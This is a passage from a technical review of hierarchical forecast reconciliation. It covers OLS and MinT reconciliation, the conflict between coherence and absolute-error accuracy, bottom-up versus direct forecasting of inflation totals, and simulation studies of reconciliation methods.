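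The mistake came from MinT's condition that coherent forecasts stay unchanged (**SGS** = **S**, where **G** is the matrix that turns the base forecasts into bottom-level forecasts). A method that meets this condition keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased, and researchers assumed the condition was also necessary. An equal split violates it, since it changes coherent forecasts of 90, 55 and 35 to 90, 45 and 45. But it still keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased in this hierarchy, because the children's expected values are always equal and an equal split leaves them unchanged.

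The counterexample refutes the word "never", but it gives little support for top-down forecasting, because it requires each child's share of the expected total to stay fixed and the forecaster to know that share. If one child's expected value were 2 + 0.8*f* instead, the correct shares would change with *f* and any fixed split would be biased.

### Medians don't add up

The OLS guarantee applies to squared error, the measure used so far, and does not carry over to absolute error. Suppose the base forecasts are again 100, 55 and 35, and the actual values are 90, 55 and 35, so only the country's forecast is wrong. OLS reconciliation lowers the total squared error from 100 to 66.7 but raises the total absolute error from 10 to 13.3, because it reduces the country's error by 3.3 and adds an error of 3.3 to each of the other two forecasts.

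A deeper problem is that the best forecasts for absolute error are medians, which generally don't add up. (A median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.) Suppose two children are independent and each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The probability that a child exceeds *x* is $e^{-x}$, so its median is ln 2, or 0.693. The probability that the total exceeds *x* is $(1+x)e^{-x}$, which equals one half at *x* = 1.678. The children's medians sum to only 1.386, so the best forecasts for absolute error are not coherent. The means do add up, since they are 1 for each child and 2 for the total.

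Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, concludes that forecasters have to choose between forecasts that add up and forecasts that minimize the mean absolute error (MAE) or mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). He was replying to *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023), whose recommendations included measures based on absolute error. Kolassa compares medians with other *quantile forecasts*, such as the level that demand will stay below 95% of the time. Hardly anyone expects these to add up, because the child series are unlikely to reach their highest levels at the same time. In the exponential example, the 95% levels are 3.00 for each child and 4.74 for the total. A median is the 50% level, so Kolassa sees no more reason to expect medians to add up.

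Percentage errors make the conflict worse. In one of Kolassa's examples, two uncorrelated children each have a mean of 2 and a skewed distribution. The forecasts with the smallest expected percentage error are 0.693 for each child and 2.674 for the total, almost twice the sum of the children's. When the children tend to move together, the best forecast for the total falls to 1.667, and when they tend to move in opposite directions, it rises to 3.556. The best forecasts for squared error are 2 for each child and 4 for the total in all three cases.

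How much accuracy coherence sacrifices depends on the error measure and on how skewed the data are. In the exponential example, the coherent forecasts with the smallest total expected absolute error are about 0.777, 0.777 and 1.553. Their expected absolute errors sum to 2.450, against 2.438 for the medians, so coherence raises the error by only half of one percent, even though the distribution is heavily skewed. Using the means instead raises it by almost 5%. For symmetric distributions, the median equals the mean and the conflict disappears. Kolassa warns, however, that daily sales of a single product in a single store are usually low counts and far from symmetric.

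One solution, which Kolassa favours, is to require the whole joint distribution to be coherent instead of the individual forecasts. The forecaster simulates many possible futures for the children and sums the children in each one to get the parent, so every simulated future is coherent. Each series' forecast is then whichever summary of its simulated values suits the user. In the exponential example, the medians of the simulated values would be close to 0.693, 0.693 and 1.678. These medians don't add up, even though the values within each simulated future do. A business that needs a single consistent plan would still do better with the means.

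### Protecting the forecast that matters

A tourism board that mainly needs a national forecast, and already has a good one, may find that reconciliation makes it worse. In the next example, a country has two states, A and B, with two zones each. Every base forecast is exactly right except the one for state A, which is 10 too high.

| Series | Actual value | Base forecast | OLS | OLS with the country fixed | OLS without A's forecast |
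|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 100 | 100 | 102.86 | 100 | 100 |
| State A | 60 | 70 | 64.76 | 63.33 | 60 |
| State B | 40 | 40 | 38.10 | 36.67 | 40 |
| Each zone of A | 30 | 30 | 32.38 | 31.67 | 30 |
| Each zone of B | 20 | 20 | 19.05 | 18.33 | 20 |
| Total squared error | | 100 | 47.6 | 33.3 | 0 |

OLS reconciliation halves the total squared error, but it corrects only about half of A's error and makes the other six forecasts worse.

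One solution is to hold the national forecast fixed and reconcile the others around it. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2021) proposed a method that does this for all the series at one level. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) extends it to series from different levels, so that a company could fix its total and a few key products that experts have adjusted by hand. The method minimises the same weighted sum of squared adjustments as MinT, but leaves the chosen forecasts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that it keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased.

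The forecaster can't fix just any set of series. Fixing the country at 100 and A at 70 forces B to be 30, so the forecaster can't also fix B at its forecast of 40. A negative forecast for a fixed series stays negative, even if the method requires the others to be positive.

Reconciliation can neither worsen nor improve a forecast that is held fixed. In the earlier example of a country with two regions, the base forecasts were 100, 55 and 35. With the country fixed at 100 and equal weights, the regional forecasts become 60 and 40. If the actual values are 100, 60 and 40 (outcome A), all three forecasts are perfect. If they are 92, 54 and 38 (outcome B), the total squared error rises from 74 to 104, because the regional forecasts have been adjusted to match a country forecast that was 8 too high. The forecaster needs a good reason to trust the fixed forecast, such as a long record of small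 errors.

The opposite approach is to leave out forecasts that seem poor. In the last column of the table, A's base forecast has no influence, and A gets a new forecast from its zones. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* (Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya, 2025) automates the choice by penalizing the use of each series' base forecast, so that the method drops forecasts that contribute too little. It must keep at least as many forecasts as there are bottom-level series, because with fewer it couldn't reconstruct the rest.

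They tested this on 500 simulated hierarchies shaped like the one in the table, after deliberately spoiling the forecast for A. The figures below are changes in the root mean squared error of one-quarter-ahead forecasts, relative to the base forecasts.

| Method | Top | Middle | Bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | +8.5% | −28.2% | +22.9% | −4.2% |
| OLS with selection (lasso version) | −0.2% | −46.9% | +0.9% | −22.1% |
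| MinT with shrinkage | −0.3% | −47.6% | +0.7% | −22.6% |
| Bottom-up | −1.0% | −47.7% | 0.0% | −23.0% |

OLS needed selection to perform well, but MinT with shrinkage did as well without it, because it already gave less weight to A's forecast, whose past errors were large. Bottom-up, which never uses A's forecast, did slightly better still. Selection is also not always reliable. When the top-level forecast was the spoiled one, another version of the method, which searches for the best subset of series, raised the average error by 2.4% relative to the base forecasts, barely better than the 3.1% increase from plain OLS. The lasso version reduced the error by 28.2%.

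A less drastic option is to keep every forecast but change how the method penalises adjustments. Least squares penalises a large adjustment heavily, so it spreads A's error over its neighbours. Wang, Wang and colleagues replace the square with other penalties, including the absolute value. In the seven-series example, lowering A by 10 closes both of the gaps it causes, and any other way of closing them requires a larger total adjustment. The absolute-value penalty therefore corrects A completely and leaves the other six forecasts unchanged. In their simulations, this penalty with equal weights often did well at medium and long horizons, sometimes better than any other method, and it doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix.

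## Adding up component forecasts or forecasting the total directly

Long before anyone reconciled forecasts, economists asked whether a forecaster who needs only the total should predict it from its own history or add up forecasts of its parts (the bottom-up method). They compare the two methods only by the error in the forecast of the total.

### When the true process is known

Lütkepohl showed, in a 1984 article and a 1987 book, that for a broad class of linear processes, adding up the children's forecasts is at least as accurate, in mean squared error, as forecasting the total from its own past. This result assumes that the forecaster knows the process that generates the children, including how each child responds to the others' past values. Kohn (1982), in *When is an aggregate of a time series efficiently forecast by its past?*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the two forecasts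 to be equally accurate.

The children's histories determine the total's history, but not the other way round, so a forecaster who has them knows at least as much as one who has only the total's. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, show how this affects accuracy. The error of a forecast from the total's history is the error of the best forecast from the children's histories plus the difference between the two forecasts. Past data cannot predict the first part, so it is uncorrelated with the second. The mean squares of the two parts therefore add, and the forecast from the total's history has a mean squared error at least as large as that of the forecast from the children's.

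In this argument, the gain comes entirely from the extra information in the children's histories, not from additivity. Hendry and Hubrich point out that predicting the total directly from those histories loses nothing, because expected values given the same information add up anyway.

For two children that each depend on last month's values of both, the expected total next month is

$$
(\pi_{11}+\pi_{21})\,y_1 + (\pi_{12}+\pi_{22})\,y_2,
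$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the effect of child *j*'s latest value on child *i*'s next one. The total's own past is enough if the two sums in brackets are equal. One more unit in either child then raises next month's expected total by the same amount, so it doesn't matter which child moved.

### Two examples with numbers

Suppose two children are independent first-order autoregressions, so each child's deviation from its average next month is a fixed fraction of this month's deviation plus a surprise with a variance of 1. The fraction is 0.9 for the first child and 0.1 for the second. If the total is 2 above its average entirely because of the first child, the total is expected to be 1.8 above average next month. If it is entirely because of the second child, the total is expected to be 0.2 above average. A forecaster who sees only the total has to compromise between these two forecasts.

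Earlier totals help a little, because a high value that has lasted for months probably comes from the persistent child. *Understanding and Forecasting Aggregate and Disaggregate Price Dynamics* (Bermingham and D'Agostino, 2010) cites the standard result that two such children add up to an ARMA(2,1) process, which depends on two past values and one past surprise. The variance of the surprises, *x*, is the mean squared error of forecasting the total directly from its own past. In this example it solves *x* + 1/*x* = 2.82, which gives 2.40. Summing the children's forecasts gives a mean squared error of 2.

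In another version of the example, each child's next value is 0.5 times its own latest value plus 0.4 times the other child's. Both sums in the condition are 0.9, so the total's own past is enough to forecast it. But a forecaster who predicts each child only from its own past misses how each child affects the other.

| Forecast of the total | Independent children (0.9 and 0.1) | Children with spillovers |
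|---|---|---|
| Children forecast from the full process, then summed | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Each child forecast from its own past, then summed | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Total forecast from its own past | 2.40 | 2.00 |

The theorem covers only the top row. Most businesses that forecast bottom-up use a separate model for each product or store, which is the middle row. In that case, either method can be more accurate, even if every model is correct for the history it uses.

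### Why the ranking can reverse in practice

Forecasters also have to estimate their models. Suppose the independent children have persistences of 0.6 and 0.5 instead. With known coefficients, summing the children's forecasts is still more accurate, but its mean squared error is 2.000, against 2.007 for a simple autoregression for the total. A forecaster who doesn't know that the children are independent has to estimate two coefficients for each child. By a standard approximation, with *T* months of data, this raises the summed forecast's error to 2(1 + 2/*T*), while estimating the total's single coefficient raises the direct forecast's error to 2.007(1 + 1/*T*). The direct forecast is then more accurate unless the forecaster has at least about 280 months of data, or 23 years. With persistences of 0.9 and 0.1, three years of data would be more than enough to make summing more accurate.

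The models may also be wrong. In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), Grunfeld and Griliches argued that economists rarely know enough about individual firms or households to specify their equations correctly, and that such mistakes can affect an equation for the total less. In *Data Aggregation and Information Loss* (1968), Orcutt, Watts and Edwards argued for using detailed data, because adding series up before estimation discards the differences between them, which help to show how each one behaves. The total's model can also be misspecified. Bermingham and D'Agostino note that if many autoregressive children add up to a total, its correct model can need more lags than there are data points.

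The common rule that bottom-up forecasting works when the children's errors cancel and fails when they share a sign applies to model mistakes but not to surprises. If five component models all omit the oil price and each contributes 0.1 percentage points too little to the inflation forecast, the sum is 0.5 points too low. If the five mistakes are independent and typically 0.1 points in size, the sum is typically off by only 0.22 points. Correlated surprises, such as a sudden rise in oil prices that pushes up every component, make the total harder to forecast but don't favour either method, because the direct forecast misses them too.

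### Inflation in the euro area

Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly on inflation, because statistical offices publish the components along with the total. A consumer price index is a weighted average of its components, so the weighted components are the child series. Hubrich (2005), in *Forecasting euro area inflation*, compared direct forecasts with summed component forecasts and found that summing did not necessarily help predict annual inflation a year ahead.

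Hendry and Hubrich's 2006 paper extends that work. They split the index into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. Their data start in January 1992, and they re-estimated their models each month from January 1998 to December 2000, forecasting up to 12 months ahead. Some of the models were *vector autoregressions* (VARs), which predict each series from recent values of all the series. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points of annual inflation.

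| Model | 1 month, direct | 1 month, summed | 12 months, direct | 12 months, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, lags chosen by Schwarz criterion | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.740 | 0.880 |
| Autoregression, lags chosen by Akaike criterion | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| VAR of the components only | – | 0.151 | – | 1.402 |
| VAR of total and components, one lag | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
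| VAR of total and components, variables selected by software | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

The simplest method, an autoregression for the total, gave the best forecast a year ahead. Summing forecasts from the components' autoregressions gave a 19% larger error. But with the Akaike criterion, which tends to keep more lags, summing was slightly better, so the choice of lags mattered more than whether the total was forecast directly or by summing.

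The VAR of the components is the closest of these to the full process in the theorem, but it did worst by far. With two lags of five components, each equation had ten coefficients and a constant, estimated from as few as six years of monthly data.

The last two rows are the most relevant to additivity because the direct and summed forecasts use much the same information. Their errors differ by less than 2% at both horizons, which is close to the earlier result that least-squares forecasts from identical predictors add up exactly.

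Hendry and Hubrich cite Hubrich's explanation that the summed forecasts were poor because unexpected shocks hit several components in the same direction, so the errors didn't cancel. That explains why the errors were large, but the same shocks also moved the total, so they would have affected direct forecasts too. The paper's other possible explanations, changing weights and changing correlations between the components, seem more promising. For example, the correlation between monthly changes in services prices and in the whole index was 0.71 in the data up to January 1998 and 0.49 in the data up to the end of 2001.

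The test is also small, with only 36 starting dates. The year-ahead forecasts overlap heavily, so they cover only about four separate years. Hendry and Hubrich left out significance tests because such tests are unreliable in samples this short.

### Putting the components into the model of the total

Hendry and Hubrich propose forecasting the total directly but including the components among its predictors. This uses the information in the child series without forecasting each one. In the euro area, the method rarely beat the autoregression, and it did even worse when they extended the data to 2004.

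The results for the United States were better. The 2006 paper splits the consumer price index into food, industrial goods, services and energy. With data starting in 1990, the components improved forecasts one month ahead but not further out. With data starting in 1980, they also improved forecasts a year ahead. Hendry and Hubrich conclude that components are useful only when the data vary enough, as they did in the 1980s. But all the year-ahead models, including those with components, were more accurate when estimated on data starting in 1990. The year-ahead improvement is therefore weaker than it first appears, because the older data had made the autoregression used for comparison less accurate.

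Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, develop the method further and report that simulations and forecasts of US inflation before and after 1984 support it. They also revise the explanation of when it works. Parameter shifts at the time of the forecast affect every method's accuracy but not how the methods rank. The methods differ in accuracy because of misspecification and estimation error, which forecasters can reduce by selecting a few components or compressing the components into common factors.

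Bermingham and D'Agostino strongly favored summing component forecasts. They used US consumer prices from 1959 to 2009, split into 3, 15, 50 and 169 items, and euro-area prices from 1996 to 2009, split into 5, 12 and 32. Summed forecasts were more accurate than direct ones in both datasets, provided that the model suited the data. In the US data, where prices move together, simple autoregressions did poorly and models that capture the common movement did well. In the euro area, where the components moved more independently, simple autoregressions did best. The condition about the model matters because a forecaster has to choose one before seeing which works.

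### Tests since 2020

Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol (2020), in *Weigh(t)ing the basket*, ran a larger euro-area test. They made forecasts at 56 dates from June 2005 to March 2019, using mostly the data available at each date. They used two Bayesian VARs, which limit overfitting by pulling the coefficients towards simple default values. One model contained all five components and the other the total, and both included the same economic predictors.

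At the reported horizons, from one month to three years, the error of the summed forecast was between 0.96 and 1.02 times that of the direct forecast, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Both models included energy prices, the most volatile component, and used the same assumptions about their future path, so in theory one would expect a near tie.

In individual countries, summing the component forecasts was much more accurate at very short horizons. One month ahead, its error was 24% lower than the direct forecast's in France and 62% lower in the Netherlands, with Germany, Italy and Spain in between. At 12 months, the two methods were within 6% of each other everywhere. Chalmovianský and colleagues also tried modelling each component separately, but this always did worse than the joint model. When they scored the whole predicted distribution instead of a single number,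 the direct model was better for the euro area up to 18 months ahead.

The Brazilian results depend heavily on the forecasting method. Boaretto and Medeiros (2023), in *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, forecast inflation from January 2014 to June 2022 with about 90 economic predictors and split the price index into 3, 9 or 19 parts. The table shows forecast errors for inflation over the next 12 months, divided by the error of the central bank's survey of professional forecasters.

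| Method | Total directly | 3 parts | 9 parts | 19 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.987 | 1.050 | 1.067 | 1.318 |
| Adaptive lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors) | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.954 | 1.005 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.918 | 0.923 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

Every finer split made the autoregression's summed forecast worse. The lasso gained 6% from splitting inflation into three parts, which the central bank defines by how prices are set: administered prices, goods that trade internationally, and goods and services that don't. With 19 parts, the gain disappeared. The lowest error, 0.900, came from summing forecasts of nine parts made with another method, which averages many small regressions. Boaretto and Medeiros compared more than 40 combinations of method and split, so the small differences among the best combinations mean little.

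### Choosing between them

Summing the child forecasts is probably more accurate than forecasting the total directly when the children behave differently and each has a long enough history to show it. Summing also has an advantage at short horizons if the forecaster knows something specific about one child, such as an announced change in a regulated price. A joint model of the children is preferable to separate models if there are few enough children to estimate the joint model well.

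Forecasting the total directly makes more sense when the children respond to the same forces. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2020) cites Granger's result that a common component can dominate the total even if it is unimportant in each child. Separate child models can then miss a pattern that is obvious in the total. Short histories, frequent changes to the product range and horizons of a year or more also favour the direct forecast, although the evidence from inflation forecasts is mixed at long horizons.

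A forecaster can partly check this in advance. *Forecasting an aggregate of cointegrated disaggregates* (2000) develops a test of the equality condition for children that drift over time but keep a stable long-run relationship. In its simulations, whether a model met the condition was closely related to how well it forecast new data. If the condition holds, a model of the total is enough. Otherwise, adding a few well-chosen components to that model may capture most of the benefit, and a forecaster who also needs the child forecasts can keep both these and the total forecasts and reconcile them.

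## Simulations and invented hierarchies

In a simulation, researchers choose the process that generates the data, so they can calculate the lowest error any forecast could achieve. They can also change one condition at a time, which helps separate the effect of additivity from the other effects of reconciliation.

### Correlated errors and short series

Wickramasuriya and colleagues tested MinT on simulated data when they introduced it, and later researchers have reused their designs. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*, describe the basic design, in which four bottom-level series of 60, 180 or 300 observations each add up in pairs and then to a total. Other versions had seasonal patterns, a larger hierarchy, or noise that cancelled out in the total.

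Wickramasuriya later varied the correlation between the surprises in paired bottom-level series from −0.8 to 0.8. On the data used for fitting, the improvement from every method generally shrank as the correlation rose. A larger simulation, with 43 series (36 at the bottom level), tested the methods on new data. Its series influence one another, but each base forecast uses only its own series' history. The table shows the change in mean squared error for one-step-ahead forecasts of the whole hierarchy, over 1,000 repetitions. *Free combination* regresses each series on all the base forecasts, without MinT's requirement to leave coherent forecasts unchanged.

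| Method | No negative correlations, 100 observations | No negative correlations, 500 observations | Mixed correlations, 100 observations | Mixed correlations, 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −4.6% | −7.4% | −17.4% | −16.2% |
| OLS reconciliation | −4.3% | −3.7% | −6.4% | −5.8% |
| Variance scaling | −14.0% | −15.5% | −28.8% | −27.7% |
| MinT with shrinkage | −17.3% | −23.0% | −35.0% | −37.7% |
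| Free combination | +9.2% | −31.0% | −36.7% | −61.0% |

Every method did better when some of the correlations were negative, probably because negatively correlated surprises partly cancel in the totals. Reconciliation can't correct surprises, so it removes a larger share of the error when they are small. Consistent with this, most of the gain was at the top. With mixed correlations and 100 observations, MinT with shrinkage cut the total's mean squared error by 62.5% and the bottom level's by 12.2%.

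Steinmeister and Pauly worked with far shorter series, of 15, 30 or 60 observations. They held back the last few for scoring, so the shortest series left only 11 for fitting. Their hierarchy had 15 series, which gives MinT's covariance matrix 120 distinct entries. MinT still helped. In the design with correlated series, it lowered the root mean squared error by an average of 5.2% for exponential smoothing forecasts and 9.1% for ARIMA forecasts. (A 5% fall in root mean squared error is roughly a 10% fall in mean squared error.)

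Their own method reconciles one parent with its two children at a time, and repeats this across the hierarchy until the forecasts stop changing. Each step needs only six entries, and the average reductions rose to 6.1% and about 10%. For exponential smoothing, structural scaling, which estimates nothing from past errors, also beat MinT, with a reduction of 5.7%. So reconciliation is still worth doing when series are very short, but with simpler weights.

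### Averaging direct and indirect forecasts

Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2021), in *Understanding forecast reconciliation*, explain the improvement in accuracy by linking reconciliation to *forecast combination*, the older practice of averaging several forecasts of the same quantity. They interpret reconciliation as averaging each series' direct and indirect forecasts. When there are two children, for example, OLS gives the direct forecast a weight of 2/3 and the indirect forecast a weight of 1/3.

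Those weights are the best possible in one simple case. Suppose the three base forecasts have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. North's direct forecast then has an error variance of 1, and its indirect forecast, the country's minus South's, has an error variance of 2. The best average of two forecasts with uncorrelated errors weights them in inverse proportion to their variances, here 2 to 1. Its error variance is

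$$
\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3},
$$

which is a third less than that of the direct forecast.

If the variances differ, the noisiest series gains most. If North's error variance is 4 and the other two stay at 1, North's indirect forecast still has a variance of 2, so it is now better than the direct one. The best average of the two cuts North's variance by two thirds, from 4 to 1.33. South's indirect forecast has a variance of 5, so the best average only lowers South's variance from 1 to 0.83. Hollyman and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where simple averages significantly improved forecasts for the series that were noisiest and hardest to forecast.

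Their averages combine complete sets of coherent forecasts. Each set takes the forecasts at one level of the hierarchy as given, so *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) calls the procedure that produces these sets "level conditional coherent" reconciliation.

Averaging can't correct surprises, however, because a surprise puts a series' direct and indirect forecasts off by the same amount.

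### The same constraint with different information

Nguyen and colleagues built a simulation to separate the value of the constraint from the value of combining information. It uses their hierarchy with a hidden common factor, *f*. Call the two children A and B. The process is

$$
f_t = 0.6 f_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{f,t}, \qquad
A_t = 1 + 0.8 f_t + \varepsilon_{A,t}, \qquad
B_t = 1 + 0.8 f_t + \varepsilon_{B,t},
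$$

and the parent is A + B. The three shocks are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Each base forecast again uses the correct model for that series' own history.

They compare OLS reconciliation and MinT with free combination, which they call *information combination*. Its formula for series *i* is

$$
\tilde{y}_i = \beta_{i1}\,\hat{y}_{\text{parent}} + \beta_{i2}\,\hat{y}_A + \beta_{i3}\,\hat{y}_B,
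$$

with an optional constant. Unlike MinT, which uses only the gap, free combination can improve forecasts that already add up, and the user can include extra forecasts from elsewhere. In the simulation, both methods use the true coefficients.

In a second version of the simulation, B's forecaster knows the factor's next value, and the other two forecasts are unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a finance ministry that forecasts government spending and knows its own payment schedule for the next year. The table shows the total squared error, averaged over 10,000 one-step-ahead forecasts.

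| Forecasts | Each forecast uses its own history | B's forecaster knows the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| OLS reconciliation | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Free combination | 8.484 | 3.952 |

When each forecast used only its own history, OLS reconciliation lowered the error by 0.2%, MinT by 0.4% and free combination by 1.3%. Little improvement was possible because nearly all of the error was unpredictable. A and B respond to the factor in the same way and are equally noisy, so the history of their sum contains as much information about the factor as their separate histories do. The parent's own forecast is therefore the best possible from all three histories.

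The rest is arithmetic. The parent's error variance is 4.99, of which 2 comes from the children's own noise and 2.99 from the factor. The best forecast of each child is half the parent's forecast. Its error variance is a quarter of 2.99, plus 1 for the child's own noise, or 1.75 in all. A child's forecast from its own history has an error variance of 1.80, which is barely worse. The lowest possible total is 4.99 + 1.75 + 1.75 = 8.49, and the base forecasts' theoretical total is 8.59. (Nguyen and colleagues write that free combination still falls short of what the full histories would allow. That is true in general, but not in this symmetrical example, and their figure of 8.484 agrees with the arithmetic.)

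MinT misses most of even this small gain because it adjusts forecasts only in response to the gap between the parent's forecast and the sum of the children's forecasts. Suppose noise alone has put A one unit above its usual level and B one unit below. A's forecast mistakenly rises by 0.27 and B's mistakenly falls by 0.27. The parent's forecast and the sum of the children's forecasts stay the same, so no gap appears and MinT has nothing to correct. Opposite mistakes like these make up about three quarters of the error that a better use of the histories would remove. Free combination removes them by halving the parent's forecast, and a plain top-down split would remove them too.

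When B's forecaster knows the factor, the lowest possible total is 4, which comes from the children's own noise and its effect on the parent. Free combination reaches this minimum by using B's forecast for A as well, doubling it for the parent, and ignoring the other two forecasts. Its total of 3.952 is slightly below 4 by chance.

MinT cuts the error by 44%. Under this process, when the parent's forecast exceeds the sum of the children's by 1, MinT lowers the parent's by 1.87 and A's by 0.87, and leaves B's unchanged. It lowers both forecasts, instead of splitting the gap between them, because a positive gap is evidence that both assume too high a value of the factor. OLS reconciliation moves each forecast by a third of the gap, which makes B's excellent forecast about 9% worse and reduces the overall error by only 3.4%.

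The constraint and the hierarchy were the same in both versions. Giving one forecaster better information raised MinT's gain from 0.4% to 44%.

Nguyen and colleagues use this to criticise earlier simulations, which usually produce each base forecast from a model of a single series. Such forecasts rarely meet MinT's unbiasedness condition. In the simulations of Wickramasuriya and colleagues, they meet it at only one setting, so at every other setting part of the measured gain could come from combining information.

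The base forecasts in a hierarchy are nearly redundant, because the parent's is close to the sum of the children's. Regression can't easily separate the effects of such similar predictors, so the coefficients in a free combination are imprecise. Besides ridge regression, Nguyen and colleagues try a multivariate lasso, which can drop unhelpful forecasts entirely and still gives coherent results. They test both methods on the Australian tourism data.

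### Inventing sums

If reconciliation works by bringing in information, a forecaster doesn't need a natural hierarchy to benefit from it. Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)*, form weighted sums, called components, from any collection of series. They forecast the components along with the original series, reconcile all the forecasts with MinT's formula, and then discard the component forecasts.

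With two series, for example, the components could be half their sum and half their difference. Adding the half-difference to the half-sum gives the first series, and subtracting it gives the second. Each original series can therefore be forecast indirectly, from the component forecasts, as well as directly. Nobody needs a forecast of half the difference, and the constraint holds only because the forecaster defined the component that way.

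The theory assumes unbiased base forecasts and a known covariance matrix. Under these assumptions, MinT's theorem already implies that the error variance of each original series can't rise. Yang and colleagues also prove that it can't rise as the forecaster adds more components, which are weighted sums of the original series, even when there are more components than series. They show that a component reduces the error only if the gap between its own forecast and the same weighted sum of the original series' forecasts is correlated with the errors of those forecasts. Otherwise, the component's forecast adds no useful information to the others.

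In the worked example, all the forecast errors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and there are as many components as series. The components' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and have length one. For two series, the components could be the sum and the difference, each divided by √2. The first series' indirect forecast is then the sum of the two component forecasts divided by √2, and its error variance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Each series has two equally good forecasts, one direct and one indirect, with uncorrelated errors, so averaging them halves the error variance.

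Yang and colleagues call this example artificial, since the error in forecasting a sum will usually be correlated with the errors in forecasting its parts. This correlation is unavoidable because the surprise in a component is the weighted sum of the surprises in the series.

Their simulation is closer to real conditions. They fitted a vector autoregression to 70 Australian tourism series and used it to generate 220 artificial datasets, each with 70 series of 400 observations. The base forecasts came from ARIMA models of single series and from a *dynamic factor model*, which predicts each series from its own past and from a few patterns that all the series share. The error kept falling as they added components, up to 300. For forecasts one step ahead, the factor model was more accurate than ARIMA without components, but the two were equally accurate with 300. Random weights worked about as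 well as carefully chosen ones.

The simulations also included forecasts from the true process and from a vector autoregression of the correct form with estimated coefficients. The components did not improve these forecasts, even by reducing estimation error. This is strong evidence that components help by picking up relationships between series that models of single series miss. Even a simple model of a sum can pick up these relationships, because the sum's history partly reflects the history of every member, but a correct joint model already includes them.

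The method also worked on real data. Yang and colleagues tested it on 77 Australian tourism regions, comparing its forecasts from 169 starting dates with base forecasts from exponential smoothing. Adding just one or two *principal components*, weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible, significantly improved the forecasts' ranking at 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. For 122 monthly US economic series, principal components again gave the best-ranked forecasts. The improvement over ARIMA was significant at 1 and 6 months ahead but not at 12.

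### Grouping series at random

Most hierarchies have middle levels, such as states between a country and its regions. The usual argument for them is that adding up similar series strengthens the patterns they share. In *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering*, Zhang, Panagiotelis and Li (2024) tested this by comparing groups of similar series with random groups.

One dataset had 304 bottom-level tourism series, one for each combination of 76 regions and four purposes of travel. The other had monthly US deaths from 98 causes. At each of 121 dates for tourism and 145 for deaths, they forecast the next 12 months with exponential smoothing, then reconciled these base forecasts using MinT with shrinkage. Their score compares each error with the typical error from repeating the value of the same month a year earlier, and lower scores are better. It covers only the total and the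 bottom-level series, which every version of the hierarchy contains.

| Hierarchy | Tourism | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts, not reconciled | 0.6945 | 0.7530 |
| Total and bottom level only | 0.6944 | 0.7528 |
| Natural groups | 0.6913 | 0.7501 |
| Best of 12 automatic groupings | 0.6909 | 0.7496 |
| All groupings in one hierarchy | 0.7068 | 0.8091 |
| Average of forecasts from separate hierarchies | 0.6902 | 0.7423 |

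Reconciling with the total alone barely changed the error, as expected with 98 or 304 children under one parent. Natural groups lowered the error by about 0.4%. Of the 12 automatic groupings, only four did better than that for tourism and one for deaths, all by a tiny margin. In the tourism data, the groupings with about 300 middle-level series all did better than those with about 20.

Zhang and colleagues then shuffled the bottom-level series among the groups 100 times, keeping the shape of the hierarchy the same. A group that had contained six beach resorts might now contain six unrelated series. In the deaths data, the natural hierarchy was not significantly different from most of its shuffled versions, and three shuffled versions were significantly better. The best automatic grouping ranked near the middle of its shuffled versions.

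A repeat of the exercise used artificial data designed to favour sensible grouping. There were 120 series of six clearly different types, with rising, falling or no trend and with seasonal peaks in either odd or even periods. Over 500 repetitions, the hierarchy that grouped the series by their true type again ranked in the middle of its 100 shuffled versions. Reconciling with the total alone lowered the error score from 0.776 to 0.597, and adding the true groups lowered it only to 0.596. Adding one parent to 120 children can reduce the error this much only if the base forecasts share a mistake or the forecast of the total is very poor, so the middle levels had little left to improve in this simulation.

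Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the shape of the hierarchy rather than the similarity of the series in each group. The results for deaths support this well, but the tourism results are less clear, because the natural hierarchy was significantly better than 68 of its 100 shuffled versions and the best automatic grouping was significantly better than 70. Similarity seems to matter somewhat when the bottom-level series are very noisy, as the tourism series are. All the differences are tiny, so even the best choice of groups would make little practical difference in these data.

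Random groups can help because each middle-level series has its own forecast, which adds another indirect forecast to the average for every series beneath it. Many of the series also share patterns such as seasonality, which are easier to detect in almost any sum than in a single noisy series. However, putting all the groupings into one hierarchy made the forecasts worse than no reconciliation, by 7% for deaths, probably because the covariance matrix had become too large to estimate well. Reconciling with each grouping separately and averaging the results avoided this problem and gave the lowest errors in both datasets.

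### How much is due to additivity

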